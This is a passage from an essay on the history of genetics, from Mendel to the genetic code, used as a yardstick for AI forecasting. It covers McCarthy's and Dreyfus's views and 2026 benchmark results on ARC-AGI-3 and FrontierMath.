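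George Beadle first looked for the link between genes and chemistry in the eye colours of flies, but flies' eyes were too small and their biochemistry too complicated. He and Edward Tatum switched to a bread mould that makes most of its own vitamins. They irradiated its spores with X-rays and looked for offspring that grew only when fed a particular vitamin. In 1941 they reported that each mutation blocked one step in making the vitamin, and each step needs its own enzyme. Biologists now had good evidence that genes control proteins, though genes might still have been proteins themselves.

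### From protein to DNA

Most biologists thought genes were made of protein. Chromosomes contain both protein and DNA, and proteins vary enormously, whereas DNA has only four building blocks, each with a different base: adenine, cytosine, guanine or thymine (A, C, G and T). Phoebus Levene, the leading expert on DNA, held that it contained the four in equal amounts and repeated them in the same order throughout, which would have left it unable to carry genetic information.

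DNA was a more popular candidate for the genetic material at the turn of the twentieth century than it was a few decades later. Lederberg (1994), in *The Transformation of Genetics by DNA*, quotes the cell biologist E. B. Wilson taking the idea seriously in 1906 and abandoning it by 1925, because the stained material in chromosomes seemed to disappear from growing egg cells. A reliable stain for DNA arrived just as Wilson was writing in 1925 and restored confidence that the DNA did not disappear, but by then biochemists were becoming more enthusiastic about proteins.

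In 1944 Oswald Avery, Colin MacLeod and Maclyn McCarty published an experiment on pneumococci, bacteria that cause pneumonia. Pneumococci are dangerous only if they have a sugary capsule. Fred Griffith had found in 1928 that harmless pneumococci could acquire a capsule from the remains of dangerous ones and pass it on to their descendants. Avery's group purified the substance responsible and identified it as DNA.

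The purity of the sample was the main difficulty. A microgram of DNA that is 99.99% pure can still contain about a billion protein molecules, and a critic could argue that these caused the result. Alfred Mirsky, a biochemist at the same institute, persistently made this argument. It was also unclear whether bacteria had genes at all. Lederberg, who was a student in New York at the time and later won a Nobel Prize for work on bacterial genetics, lists seven interpretations of the result. In one, the DNA merely caused a gene to mutate, and in another, the active substance was a virus.

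Lederberg rejects the comparison some commentators have made between the reception of Avery's paper and that of Mendel's, because other scientists cited Avery's almost 300 times between 1945 and 1954. They argued about it and did more experiments, as scientists should with a surprising claim. In 1952 Alfred Hershey and Martha Chase found that a virus infecting a bacterium injects mostly DNA and leaves most of its protein outside. Lederberg considers their measurements less rigorous than those McCarty and Rollin Hotchkiss had already made on pneumococci, though people often treat the Hershey-Chase experiment as the decisive one. He thinks the critics were simply exhausted by 1953, when the double helix made it plausible that DNA was the gene.

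James Watson and Francis Crick built their model of DNA from other people's results. By 1951 chemists had worked out how the units of DNA link into a chain. X-ray studies by Maurice Wilkins, Rosalind Franklin and others gave the dimensions of the molecule. Erwin Chargaff had found that the amount of A always matches the amount of T, and the amount of G matches the amount of C, whereas Levene had believed that all four bases occur in equal amounts. In the model, two chains wind around each other, with A opposite T and G opposite C. Each chain therefore determines the other, which suggests how a cell copies its genes. The bases along one chain can come in any order, so their order can carry information.

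### An elegant code that was wrong

Before the discovery of the double helix, nobody could ask how the order of bases in DNA determines the order of amino acids in a protein. The National Library of Medicine's *Defining the Genetic Coding Problem, 1954-1957* says the term "genetic code" had no meaning until then.

There are four bases and about twenty amino acids. One base can specify only four amino acids and two bases only 4 × 4 = 16, so a code needs at least three bases per amino acid, which gives 64 triplets. It was unclear why there were 64 triplets for only about twenty amino acids, and what determines where a triplet begins if nothing separates it from the next.

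In *Comma-less Codes*, Crick, Griffith and Orgel (1956) answered both puzzles at once. They wrote the note for the RNA Tie Club, a group of twenty scientists whom the physicist George Gamow had gathered to work on the code. They supposed that some triplets stand for an amino acid, that the others are nonsense, and that reading a message from the wrong base always gives nonsense. They then asked how many triplets could make sense.

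If a code must make sense from only one starting point, AAA cannot stand for an amino acid, because two in a row give AAAAAA, and a reader who starts one base late still finds AAA. The same is true of CCC, GGG and the triplet that repeats the fourth base, which leaves 60 of the 64 triplets.

If AAC makes sense, two in a row give AACAAC. A reader who starts one base late finds ACA, and one who starts two bases late finds CAA, so both must be nonsense. The remaining 60 triplets form 20 such sets of three, in which each triplet is a rotation of the others, and at most one from each set can make sense. The maximum is therefore 20, and "Codes Without Commas" gives a set of 20 that works.

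*Codes Without Commas*, published in May 1957, set out a theory that used no chemistry and gave exactly the right number of amino acids. ChemistryViews describes the theory as so beautiful that it seemed it had to be right.

The number 20 was weaker evidence than it looked, because several incompatible theories produced it. Gamow had already thought he had found twenty kinds of cavity along the DNA molecule, one for each amino acid. *The Roots of Bioinformatics* describes another of his schemes, from 1955, in which the order of bases within a triplet makes no difference. That also gives exactly 20 combinations: four with one base three times, twelve with one base twice, and four with three different bases. Hayes, in *Ode to the Code*, sees an urge in this period to find something singular and superlative about the code.

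Crick and his co-authors were more cautious about their idea than their admirers were. They began their note with Francis Bacon's warning that nature is subtler than argument, and ended by saying the idea could conceivably have some biological importance. They also mentioned that a cell might simply start at one end of the message and read it three bases at a time. This turned out to be right, but they had no evidence for or against it, so they set it aside and developed the other idea.

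### Twenty solutions

Marshall Nirenberg was a young biochemist at the US National Institutes of Health (NIH), with no experience in protein synthesis. He wanted to know whether DNA or RNA, a related molecule that has the base uracil (U) in place of T, directly controls how a cell makes protein. Nirenberg and Matthaei (1961), in *The Dependence of Cell-Free Protein Synthesis in E. coli*, and Nirenberg (2004), in *Deciphering the genetic code*, describe the method:

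1. They ground up *E. coli* bacteria with a fine powder and removed the whole cells and debris. The remaining juice could still join amino acids into protein.
2. They added an enzyme that destroys DNA and kept the juice warm for about 40 minutes. The bacteria's own protein production almost stopped, so that any new protein would stand out.
3. They prepared 20 solutions, each containing all twenty amino acids. In each solution a different amino acid was radioactive.
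4. They added poly-U, an artificial RNA that contains no base except U.
5. They used acid to separate the protein from the unused amino acids and measured its radioactivity. A strong signal would mean that the radioactive amino acid in that solution had gone into protein.

Heinrich Matthaei, a German postdoctoral researcher in Nirenberg's laboratory, did this on 27 May 1961, according to Sharrer in *Nirenberg's Genetic Code Chart, 1961-66*. Nirenberg was away in California. Only phenylalanine gave a strong signal. In the published measurements, poly-U raised the phenylalanine count from 44 to 39,800 per minute for each milligram of protein. An RNA made only of A gave 50, and one made only of C gave 38.

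Nirenberg and Matthaei also tested whether the cell extract was making protein in the normal way. In one series, the complete mixture gave 29,500 counts. Leaving out the ribosomes, the particles on which cells build proteins, reduced the count to 52. An enzyme that destroys RNA reduced it to 120, whereas one that destroys DNA hardly changed it. They then had to prove that the product was a chain of phenylalanine, which almost no solvent dissolves. Nirenberg went to the laboratory below his for advice and met Michael Sela, who had once put such a chain into an unusual mixture of acids by mistake and seen it dissolve. Nirenberg later learned that nobody else knew the mixture would dissolve it.

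Nirenberg and Matthaei concluded that one or more Us are the code for phenylalanine, but had not yet determined how many. If the number is three, UUU codes for phenylalanine, but the comma-free theory rules out UUU for the same reason as AAA. *A role for circular code properties in translation* explains that the result therefore disproved the theory.

Crick, Sydney Brenner and their colleagues provided evidence in the same year that three bases code for each amino acid. They used chemicals that apparently add a base to a gene or remove one. If a cell reads the gene in threes from a fixed starting point, one extra base shifts every triplet after it and ruins the protein. Removing a nearby base restores the later triplets. Adding three bases close together should also restore them, because it makes the message exactly one triplet longer, and the experiments showed that it did.

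Others could have reached Nirenberg's result first. A researcher in Severo Ochoa's laboratory in New York had spent a year trying to make protein from poly-A, and someone in Watson's laboratory had tried it too. The experiment probably worked in both places. But poly-A produces a chain of the amino acid lysine, which stays dissolved in the acid that everyone used to collect protein, so both laboratories threw away the result without seeing it.

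### Five years to fill the table

Nirenberg presented the poly-U result in Moscow in August 1961 to about 35 people, and Crick then arranged for him to repeat the talk to a large audience. Ochoa's laboratory soon began competing with his. Both groups made RNA with two or more bases in random order and measured which amino acids went into the protein.

Suppose such an RNA is 30% A and 70% C. A triplet with one A and two Cs in a given order then occurs 0.3 × 0.7 × 0.7 = 14.7% of the time, and a triplet with two As and one C in a given order occurs 6.3% of the time. Nirenberg's group compared such frequencies with the amounts of each amino acid in five mixtures and worked out that the triplet for histidine contains one A and two Cs. They could not determine from this whether the triplet was ACC, CAC or CCA.

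They solved this in 1964 with a much simpler test. Carrier molecules bring amino acids to the ribosomes, and Nirenberg found that a message only three bases long was enough to make the right carrier stick to a ribosome. A filter catches the ribosomes and any carriers stuck to them, while unattached carriers pass through. UUU kept phenylalanine's carrier on the filter, but UU did not.

The obstacle was now making the triplets, because most of the 64 had never been made or isolated. The laboratory ordered all 16 possible pairs of bases as raw material, at $1,500 each, but received only 15 because US Customs confiscated one and used it up testing for drugs. Eleven people needed about a year to make all the triplets and test each against twenty amino acids. Gobind Khorana's group also made the triplets, by a different method. Valášek, Lukeš and Paris (2023), in *Stops making sense*, date the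 completed table to 1966, although Brenner and his colleagues did not publish their identification of UGA as the third stop signal until 1967.

### What set the pace

Nirenberg, Matthaei and colleagues wrote in *Approximation of genetic code via cell-free protein synthesis directed by template RNA* that genetics had become highly sophisticated years earlier, while its molecular basis "lagged behind". The most obvious reason is that the necessary chemical methods did not yet exist. In the 1940s chemists could not obtain a uniform sample of DNA to analyse. Working out the code table required radioactive amino acids, enzymes for making artificial RNA, and better ways of handling both. Nirenberg credits three small improvements, including frozen extracts and a filter for washing protein, with letting his laboratory do in one day what had taken eight to ten.

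The mistaken belief that genes were made of protein also delayed progress, but it resulted from inadequate methods. Levene thought DNA was repetitive because the chemical analysis of his day was too crude to show otherwise, and scientists dropped the belief when the analysis improved. Inadequate methods don't explain the neglect of Mendel's work, because anybody with a garden could have repeated his experiment.

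Few people were also doing the work. Lederberg thinks that before the US government began funding biomedical research on a large scale after the Second World War, Avery's institute was almost the only place where his discovery could have happened. Even in about 1960, Nirenberg was the only person at the NIH studying protein synthesis outside the cell. By the mid-1960s, about twenty people in his laboratory alone had worked on the code, in competition with other groups. But more people could not have started on the code in 1920, because nobody yet knew what to look for.

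We can rarely tell how long any one of these delayed progress, but Lederberg did make one estimate. In Stanford Magazine's *He Discovered What Genes Are Made Of* (2005), an obituary of McCarty, he said that without Avery's discovery scientists would still have found the double helix, but "five to 10 years later", which would be between 1958 and 1963. The estimate is plausible, because the argument over Avery's paper led Chargaff to measure the bases of DNA, and Watson and Crick needed those measurements. But Lederberg's career began with that paper, and he thought the work deserved a Nobel Prize. Even if he was right, losing the most important discovery of the 1940s would have lengthened the century between Mendel and the genetic code by no more than a tenth.

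The argument may also have delayed work on DNA. Linus Pauling, the leading expert on the structure of large molecules, had worked with Mirsky, and Lederberg believes Mirsky's doubts led Pauling to start on DNA late.

### What geneticists expected

None of the geneticists whom Cobb quotes from the 1920s and 1930s predicted when they would know what genes consist of. In 1919 Morgan discussed two possibilities and wrote that he saw "at present no way of deciding". Max Delbrück, a physicist who had turned to genetics, left a similar question open in 1935. That year the crystallographer Dorothy Wrinch admitted that she had almost no facts with which to test her own theory, but thought that a concerted attack with the full resources of science "can hardly fail". She was right that it would succeed, though her theory wrongly gave proteins the main role. Hershey still thought after 1953 that genes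 might contain something besides DNA.

Just before 1961, theorists still disagreed about how many bases coded for each amino acid. One proposed in 1959 that it took at least five, and another proposed in 1960 that a single base was enough. In 1961, Nirenberg and Matthaei deciphered one of the code's words.

Nirenberg made the only numerical forecast from these years. In about 1959 he estimated that he would need two years to build a system that could show whether RNA or DNA directs protein synthesis, an estimate he later called "pretty accurate". When he described the plan to Bruce Ames, whom he considered one of the best young scientists at the NIH, Ames said, "It is suicidal." Both were talking about this plan, not the genetic code, and Nirenberg's longer-term aim was to make a single bacterial enzyme, penicillinase, in a test tube.

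## How the genetics comparison has held up

To get a date for AI from the genetics comparison, somebody must choose when each field began and when genetics reached its goal. The starting point for genetics could be Mendel's lectures in 1865 or the rediscovery of his results in 1900, and the endpoint could be the discovery of the double helix in 1953 or the completed genetic code in 1966. These choices give intervals of 53, 66, 88 and 101 years.

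AI has at least three reasonable starting years, and the roboticist Rodney Brooks mentions all of them in *The Origins of "Artificial Intelligence"* (2018). Artificial neural networks date from 1943, Turing published his best-known paper on machine intelligence in 1950, and the Dartmouth meeting took place in 1956. Adding each interval to each starting year gives twelve dates.

| AI starts in | 53 years (1900 to 1953) | 66 years (1900 to 1966) | 88 years (1865 to 1953) | 101 years (1865 to 1966) |
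|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1943 | 1996 | 2009 | 2031 | 2044 |
| 1950 | 2003 | 2016 | 2038 | 2051 |
| 1956 | 2009 | 2022 | 2044 | 2057 |

The dates span 61 years. Moving the start of genetics from 1900 to 1865 accounts for 35 of those years. The choice of end point in genetics accounts for another 13, and the choice of starting year in AI accounts for the remaining 13.

By late 2026, the six of the twelve dates that count genetics from 1900 had passed, and the six that count from 1865 were still to come. Whether AI is overdue or on schedule therefore depends on whether Mendel founded genetics or only anticipated it.

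The table is also hard to disprove. Every year from 1996 to 2057 is within four years of one of its dates, so if human-level AI arrives at any time in that period, someone will be able to cite a version of the comparison as a correct prediction.

At a July 2006 meeting for the fiftieth anniversary of the Dartmouth workshop, McCarthy said that human-level AI was likely but not assured by 2056, which is close to the last date in the table. This is poor evidence that he was counting from Mendel, because the speakers were answering a question about the next fifty years. Two other participants in the 1956 workshop gave quite different answers. Oliver Selfridge thought machines would still fall short of human level in 2056, and Ray Solomonoff thought really smart machines were not far off.

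Calendar years also don't measure how much work people did. Turing thought that sixty programmers could do the job in fifty years, or 3,000 person-years. Brooks estimated in 2018 that researchers had put in about a million person-years since 1956, over 300 times as much. If progress depends on effort, it makes little sense to equate a decade of AI research by thousands of people with a decade of plant crossing by a few botanists.

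### A code or a machine

The comparison also needs an end point in AI, and the genetic code is an awkward model for one. Thompson points out in *Forms of explanation and understanding for neuroscience and artificial intelligence* that people can't discuss what counts as scientific progress without a goal in mind, and asks "progress toward what?" The genetic code is knowledge, so its closest counterpart in AI would be a theory of how intelligence works, whereas human-level AI is a machine.

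McCarthy could treat these as nearly the same goal because he expected understanding to come first. In *What Is Artificial Intelligence?* (2007), an article for lay readers, he wrote that programs could do only what their designers understood well enough to program. He concluded that computers thirty years earlier had already been fast enough for human-level AI, "if only we knew how to program them". He also thought that if a computer needed a great deal of computation to match a person at some task, its designers did not understand how to do the task efficiently.

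By that standard, computer chess had gone wrong, because programs reached grandmaster level by examining enormous numbers of positions. McCarthy compared this to what would have happened if geneticists after 1910 had organised fruit fly races and concentrated on breeding flies that could win them. Early researchers had believed that whoever grasped the essence of great chess would have grasped the core of human thought, according to a history by Feigenbaum and McCorduck that Muehlhauser quotes in Coefficient Giving's *What Should We Learn from Past AI Forecasts?*

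McCarthy still had hopes for Go, where computation alone had failed. He thought people divide a Go position into smaller ones, analyse each separately and then consider how they affect each other. Programs lacked this mechanism and played very badly. He called this a "scandalous weakness" and expected research to overcome it sooner or later.

Researchers did overcome it, without programming in McCarthy's mechanism. AlphaGo combined neural networks with a search through possible moves, and it improved by reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts itself according to whether it wins or loses. A successor, AlphaZero, learned both chess and Go by playing against itself. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of claims made for deep learning, objected in a 2018 paper that AlphaZero's design included a lot of knowledge about game playing. Brooks cites the paper with approval. The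 objection counts against the claim that AlphaZero started from nothing, but it does not support McCarthy's view, because the built-in knowledge was mostly about how to search, not about how people divide up a board.

### What McCarthy's slides allowed for

In 2004 McCarthy considered the possibility that performance would come first. He lectured at Stanford on 23 March that year, according to the announcement in Sinderson's *Towards Human-level AI* (2004).

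In the slides for the lecture, McCarthy (2004) wrote that if researchers reached human-level AI through logic, they would also have learned how to represent the information a machine needs to achieve its goals. He added that a learning or evolutionary system "might achieve the human-level performance without the understanding".

The century from Mendel to the genetic code measures how long people took to understand heredity. If a machine can reach human level without anyone understanding how, that century doesn't help predict when one will.

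McCarthy thought that AI most likely needed fundamental new ideas. He asked whether "more of the same" would be enough and answered "No." His examples were computers a thousand times faster, bigger neural nets, and more facts of the same kind in CYC, a large hand-written database of common sense. He also rejected the claim, which Kurzweil seemed to make, that AI performance doubled at regular intervals. He thought neural nets should work eventually but would have to "take a more general approach", and he judged that researchers who studied the problems themselves were ahead of those who imitated the brain.

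McCarthy's concession is compatible with his "No." He was saying that a learning system might succeed without a theory, but that nobody would build such a system by enlarging the learning systems of 2004.

The slides also list what a human-level agent must be able to do, whether it uses logic or imitates biology. People must be able to tell it facts. It must revise its own concepts for new problems without human help, and take in new information without being redesigned. It must also work out what is really there from how things appear. The list is a useful test because McCarthy wrote it long before the systems that people now want to judge existed.

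### What machines could do by late 2026

The benchmark ARC-AGI-3 covers several items on McCarthy's list. Its unfamiliar turn-based puzzle games come without instructions, so a player has to explore, infer the goal, build a model of how the game works and plan ahead. People can solve all of the games. An AI model connects to them through software called a harness. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the benchmark, published *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* on 3 September 2026. It reports that Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with another, the Provider Adapter. Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

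The two harnesses differ in how much of the model's earlier work they preserve. With the Standard harness, Astra kept only the notes it saved. The Provider Adapter also preserved its reasoning between requests and condensed long conversations so it could reuse earlier work. The Standard score of 62.7% is better for comparing models under the same conditions, but the 99.9% with the Provider Adapter better shows what Astra can do when its memory works as its makers intended.

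Astra also scores 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. The company says the model had already helped solve long-standing open problems.

OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, on 17 November. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* presents it as OpenAI's model for the hardest projects. TecStudio's *GPT-6.2 Astra faz 100% no ARC-AGI-3, mas usuários apontam falhas* (2026), a Brazilian news report, says it was the first to score 100% on ARC-AGI-3, but that users have complained of faults. That score would be 0.1 points above the earlier result with the Provider Adapter harness, or 37.3 points above the one with the Standard harness, so it means little without knowing which harness was used.

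Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, combines several tests into a single index. Mynavi News' *OpenAI、GPT-6.2の第1弾「Astra」「Sol」を発表 トークン効率を高め性能も向上* (2026) gives the scores at launch as 65 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 62 for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 60 for Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. The three companies had reached roughly the same level, so the performance is unlikely to depend on one laboratory's secret.

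These results don't settle whether human-level AI has arrived. McCarthy defined it in 2007 as a program that can solve problems and achieve goals in the world as well as people can, and in 2004 he expected "smart robot servants". Puzzle games and mathematics problems don't test whether a machine can find its keys in a pocket, one of his own examples. ARC Prize defines general intelligence as the ability to acquire any skill a person can, as efficiently as a person, and one set of games can't establish that either. But nobody told Astra the rules of the games, and these results make it hard to maintain that machines can perform well only where their designers understand the task.

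Astra's result on McCarthy's test of efficiency is mixed. It needed fewer actions than most people, but ARC Prize's best run cost about $19,000 in computation. By McCarthy's reasoning, its designers still don't understand how people solve such puzzles with so little computation.

### Whether size was enough

People often credit recent progress in AI to scaling, meaning the use of more computation, more data and larger models of the same general kind. By that account, McCarthy was wrong to say "No" to bigger neural nets.

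A fair test of that "No" would take a neural network of the kind people used in 2004 and change only its size and speed. GPT-6 Astra is not such a test. OpenAI credits the model's abilities to years of research on pre-training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, and on reinforcement learning and alignment (the effort to make a model do what people intend). OpenAI has a commercial reason to advertise its research, but few people would claim that all the methods behind the model were available in 2004.

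There is also direct evidence that factors other than model size matter. In *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), OpenAI says it was puzzled by the low scores of an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics. The company ran the same model again but let it retain its reasoning and condense long conversations, and the score tripled. In one game, no leading model on the official leaderboard had got beyond the first level, but Sol now solved all six. OpenAI had an interest in a higher score, but ARC Prize's own tests of Astra later showed a similar gap between harnesses.

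Prices support a similar conclusion. GPT-6.2 Sol, the cheaper of the two November models, scored 57 on the Artificial Analysis index, about the same as the original Astra. According to Mynavi News, each task cost $1.01 with Sol and $6.24 with the original Astra, which OpenAI had released eleven weeks earlier. A price is partly a business decision and does not measure how much computation a model uses. Still, a sixfold fall in eleven weeks would be surprising if performance depended on size alone.

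McCarthy's "No" is therefore hard to refute as he worded it, because the successful systems were both bigger and different. But it was poor guidance, because someone who followed it in 2004 would have turned away from neural networks, and every leading system of 2026 is based on them. Letting a model keep its notes is useful engineering, but hardly one of the fundamental new ideas McCarthy said were missing.

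### How much anyone understands

Researchers know exactly how they have wired an artificial neural network and can measure everything that happens inside it, but they still often can't explain how it reaches a particular answer. The philosopher Chirimuuta, who quotes the theoretical neuroscientists Gao and Ganguli making the point about wiring in 2015, stresses that this does not come from a lack of expertise. She is asking what a person with all the available information could understand.

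The worm *C. elegans* has 302 neurons, and biologists have mapped every connection between them. Brooks noted in 2018 that researchers still could not simulate how those neurons produce much of the worm's behaviour. In the genetics comparison, a map of connections resembles the structure of DNA more than the genetic code. AI researchers have the structure from the beginning because they build it themselves, but they lack the equivalent of the code, a table of what the parts stand for.

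Interpretability researchers try to supply something like this table. They observe which parts of a trained network are active, propose a mechanism, and test it by experiment, much as a biologist would with an organism. Older methods tended to explain the parts of a network separately, without showing how they worked together. The blog Nintil expresses more hope for this work than for understanding living things. An artificial network consists of simple, nearly identical units, and researchers can run any experiment they like on it, whereas cells vary and behave differently in a dish than in a body.

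When ARC Prize tested Astra on an unfamiliar game, the model wrote down the mechanics as logical rules and invented a compact notation for tracking the state of play and planning its moves. McCarthy spent much of his career arguing that machines should represent the world in this way, but he expected people to work out the representation first. Researchers could read every line the model wrote without learning how the network produces those rules, so they would still lack the theory McCarthy wanted.

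Performance had begun to outpace understanding well before the large models. At the 2006 anniversary meeting, the language researcher Eugene Charniak said that statistics had taken over his field "because it works". Peter Norvig of Google pointed out that statistical programs could translate between Arabic and English with reasonable accuracy even though nobody on the research staff spoke Arabic.

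Michael Nielsen, a physicist whom Nintil quotes at length, suggests why AI could proceed in this order. Clockmakers had to build each new design and test it for months or years. They could try only a few designs, so they needed a theory to choose among them. Computers can try trillions of small variations on a network, keep those that improve its score, and continue for as long as they have a way to recognise improvement. They can test so many variations that a theory is less necessary.

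If Nielsen is right, genetics was a misleading model for AI from the start. AI researchers can search blindly wherever scoring a result takes little time or money, but geneticists could not, because Nirenberg's laboratory needed about a year to make and test its triplets.

Biologists have since had a similar experience with protein folding. The genetic code gives the order of amino acids in a protein, but not the shape into which the chain folds. Dozens of academic groups had spent decades trying to predict that shape when, in 2018, a DeepMind team of about ten people, most of them experts in machine learning, outperformed them all. The blog Nintil argues that, with some caveats, the solution came from large amounts of data and computation, not from a set of equations that predicts the shapes. It also warns against generalising from this success. Most new drugs still came from careful thought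 and exhaustive experiments, partly because nobody can test millions of treatments on human bodies and score the results.

### Two ways to read the record

One interpretation is that the time people needed to understand heredity had little bearing on when machines would be able to do what people do, which is what McCarthy and his critics were arguing about. Scaling and better methods have brought machines much closer to that, while understanding has lagged behind. This interpretation agrees with McCarthy's concession in the 2004 slides, and most of the evidence from 2026 supports it.

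The other interpretation is that AI is a young science that still has no theory. Brooks took this view in 2018, when he called the field "mostly in its research infancy" and told journalists not to come back in ten years asking for the general intelligence someone had promised them. In an essay from about 2020, he compared AI to space travel. If the Earth had twice its diameter and the same density, its surface gravity would be twice as strong, and chemical rockets might never reach orbit. Brooks argued that we do not know how deep the corresponding "gravity well" is for intelligence, and that current approaches could turn out to be "not even wrong".

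The history of heredity offers some support for this view. Moravian sheep breeders could produce better wool before Mendel's work, without understanding heredity. If today's AI developers are like those breeders, nobody has yet done for intelligence what Mendel did for heredity. The four genetic intervals would then start in 2026 at the earliest, and end no earlier than 2079, 2092, 2114 and 2127.

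These would be dates for a *theory* of intelligence, however, and capable machines would not have to wait for one, just as breeders did not have to wait for Mendel to improve their wool. People who argue that the field is young go wrong when they infer from the lack of a theory that such machines must be far off. Brooks doesn't quite make this mistake with his analogy, because he claimed not to know how far off they were. But his claim in the 2018 essay that AI was not at "any sudden inflection point" looks much weaker after eight years in which machines went from winning at Go to solving open problems in mathematics.

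His caution had a reasonable basis. He observed that human-level AI had seemed close to newcomers for over sixty years, and that each generation had argued that this time was different. That record justifies suspicion of the next enthusiast, but not the conclusion that enthusiasts will always be wrong.

Another problem with the view that AI is waiting for its genetic code is that AI may not have one. The genetic code fits on one page because it has only 64 entries, and every cell reads them in nearly the same way. Intelligence may not have such a short description. According to Nintil, simple laws are very unlikely in biological systems except in toy examples, and the same could be true of large neural networks. If so, the interval from Mendel to the code would have no counterpart in AI.

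### Deep learning as the missing idea

McCarthy said for decades that AI needed new ideas. Brooks describes deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers of artificial neurons, as largely a revival of old ones. Its main learning method, back propagation, dates from the 1980s, when most networks had two or three layers. Training deeper ones required far more computing power, a change in how each artificial neuron responds to its inputs, and a way to train the network in stages. Brooks gave twelve layers as the maximum, but one reader pointed out that commercial networks by then often had around a hundred.

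On this account, deep learning was not an idea McCarthy was waiting for, because he already knew about neural networks. In 2004 he listed them among the things that would not be enough even if made larger. Other researchers were just as dismissive. Brooks wrote in reply to a reader that "we all had decided that back propagation was a dead end" and that "we were wrong."

The neglect of back propagation looks a little like the neglect of Mendel's results, but Mendel's readers already had all the equipment they needed, whereas nobody in 1985 had computers that could train a modern network. Back propagation was more like the genetic code in that it had to wait for better equipment.

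The best candidate for a new idea may be pre-training, which researchers later applied to these networks. McCarthy wrote in 2007 that people had proposed many times since the 1940s to build a "child machine" that would improve by reading and learning from experience. He expected it to work eventually, but thought that programs did not yet understand language well enough to learn much by reading. He assumed that a program would need to understand language before it could learn from text, whereas a pre-trained network starts with almost no grasp of language and acquires it by predicting the next piece of an enormous amount of text.

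McCarthy was similarly cautious about whether an AI system could raise its own intelligence by thinking about AI. He believed this was possible, but that AI had not reached the level needed to begin. InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026), a Russian-language news report, says that GPT-6.2 Astra is OpenAI's first public model with a "high" rating for AI self-improvement, meaning it can speed up the development of new AI. The rating is OpenAI's own, and speeding up human researchers is a much smaller step than the one McCarthy had in mind, though he thought this smaller step was also out of reach in 2007.

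Pre-training comes close to the idea McCarthy awaited as a way to make machines perform, and it resembles the "more general approach" that he said neural networks would have to take. But it does not explain intelligence, because researchers can pre-train a network without learning how it solves problems. McCarthy wanted both, and the comparison with genetics encouraged him to expect them together. In 2018, Brooks instead compared deep learning to Mendeleev's periodic table of 1869, which organised the chemical elements long before anyone could explain the pattern.

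In 2007, McCarthy still refused to give a date because he thought new ideas were missing, but one of the main ideas was already twenty years old. The date was indeed unpredictable, though partly for a reason he did not give, which was that researchers had no theory that predicted how large a network had to be, or how much text it had to be trained on, before it became useful.

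## Alchemy and chemistry

Comparing AI with genetics assumes that AI will reach its goal, as genetics did. Critics of AI instead compared it with alchemy. Alchemists also had early successes, but then worked for centuries without turning lead into gold.

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus made this comparison for RAND, an American research organisation. According to Brey (2001), RAND hired him through his brother Stuart, a computer specialist there, to assess its AI programme, which Newell and Simon led. Hubert Dreyfus gave a talk at RAND in August 1964 and published a longer version as *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence* (1965).

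### Early success and sudden difficulty

Dreyfus examined four areas of AI research. In three, he found quick success on easy tasks, followed by difficulties the researchers had not expected.

In 1956, a group at Los Alamos wrote a chess program that played on a six-by-six board and beat a weak player. Nine years later, Dreyfus wrote that the only improvement was that machines could now play on a full board, though poorly. A ten-year-old novice had beaten Newell, Shaw and Simon's chess program in 35 moves.

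In 1957 the Logic Theorist, a problem-solving program by the same three researchers, proved 38 of 52 theorems from a famous work on logic. Herbert Gelernter, whose own program proved theorems in school geometry, wrote in 1960 that hardly any expert would deny that machines would be proving interesting theorems in number theory within three years, but they were not doing so in 1963.

Dreyfus's best example was machine translation. Researchers had a working mechanical dictionary by 1954, and five government agencies then spent about $16 million over ten years without getting good translations. According to Yehoshua Bar-Hillel, who reviewed the field, researchers had solved many problems quickly and thought a working system was near, but these were the simplest problems, and the few that remained were very hard.

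In the fourth area, pattern recognition, researchers had no easy early success and missed their deadlines. In 1957 a researcher promised that in about two years a machine would be able to read a whole page at a glance. In 1959 the best estimate was five years, and in 1963 a Harvard expert still saw no versatile print reader coming.

Bar-Hillel's explanation applies well beyond translation. If researchers solve the easy problems first, they will progress faster at the start than they can later, which is probably why Simon's ten-year forecasts were too optimistic. But a hard problem may still be solvable, so Dreyfus needed a further argument to show that AI was on the wrong path.

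### Climbing a tree to reach the moon

The AI researchers Edward Feigenbaum and Julian Feldman had defined progress as "displacement toward the ultimate goal". Dreyfus replied that by this definition the first man to climb a tree could claim progress towards a flight to the moon. A man at the top of a forty-metre tree has covered about a ten-millionth of the distance. His height would also have increased steadily until he reached the top, so a graph of his progress would not have shown that it was about to stop.

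Dreyfus thought AI was in this position because people solve hard problems differently from programs. Simon had recorded a chess player thinking aloud, who began by noticing that one of his opponent's rooks was undefended and only then worked through possible moves and replies. Dreyfus argued that cues from all over the board, which the player only dimly noticed, had drawn his attention to the rook. He argued that the player had not found it by working through moves, as a program could, because people consider fewer than 100 positions per move, by Newell, Shaw and Simon's own estimate.

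He thought that people, unlike programs, could also tell what is essential to a problem from what is incidental, and could tolerate ambiguity. A word's meaning depends on its context, for example, and the context depends on the meanings of the words in it, so a machine that had to settle one before the other could never start.

From this Dreyfus predicted that digital computers could handle rote association and simple formal problems, including checkers, but would make only a little progress in chess and none in everyday activities such as understanding ordinary language. Better checkers programs would therefore bring machines no closer to conversation. He wrote that research with an early success can always be continued "by those who prefer adventure to patience". He compared AI researchers to alchemists, whose success in extracting quicksilver from what looked like dirt encouraged them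 to keep trying to make gold by methods that could never work.

Dreyfus thought intelligent machines were possible, because the brain is a physical device and people ought to be able to build something like it. He conceded that a digital computer could in principle simulate a brain, but thought the calculation would take far too long. He believed real progress would require an entirely different kind of computer, and he quoted Shannon's hope for one that worked naturally with "patterns, concepts, and vague similarities".

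Modern neural networks fit Shannon's description fairly well, and they run on digital computers. Dreyfus's criticism therefore holds up much better against the hand-written rules of 1965 than against digital computers themselves. He was also wrong about chess, where Deep Blue succeeded mainly by search.

### The replies from MIT

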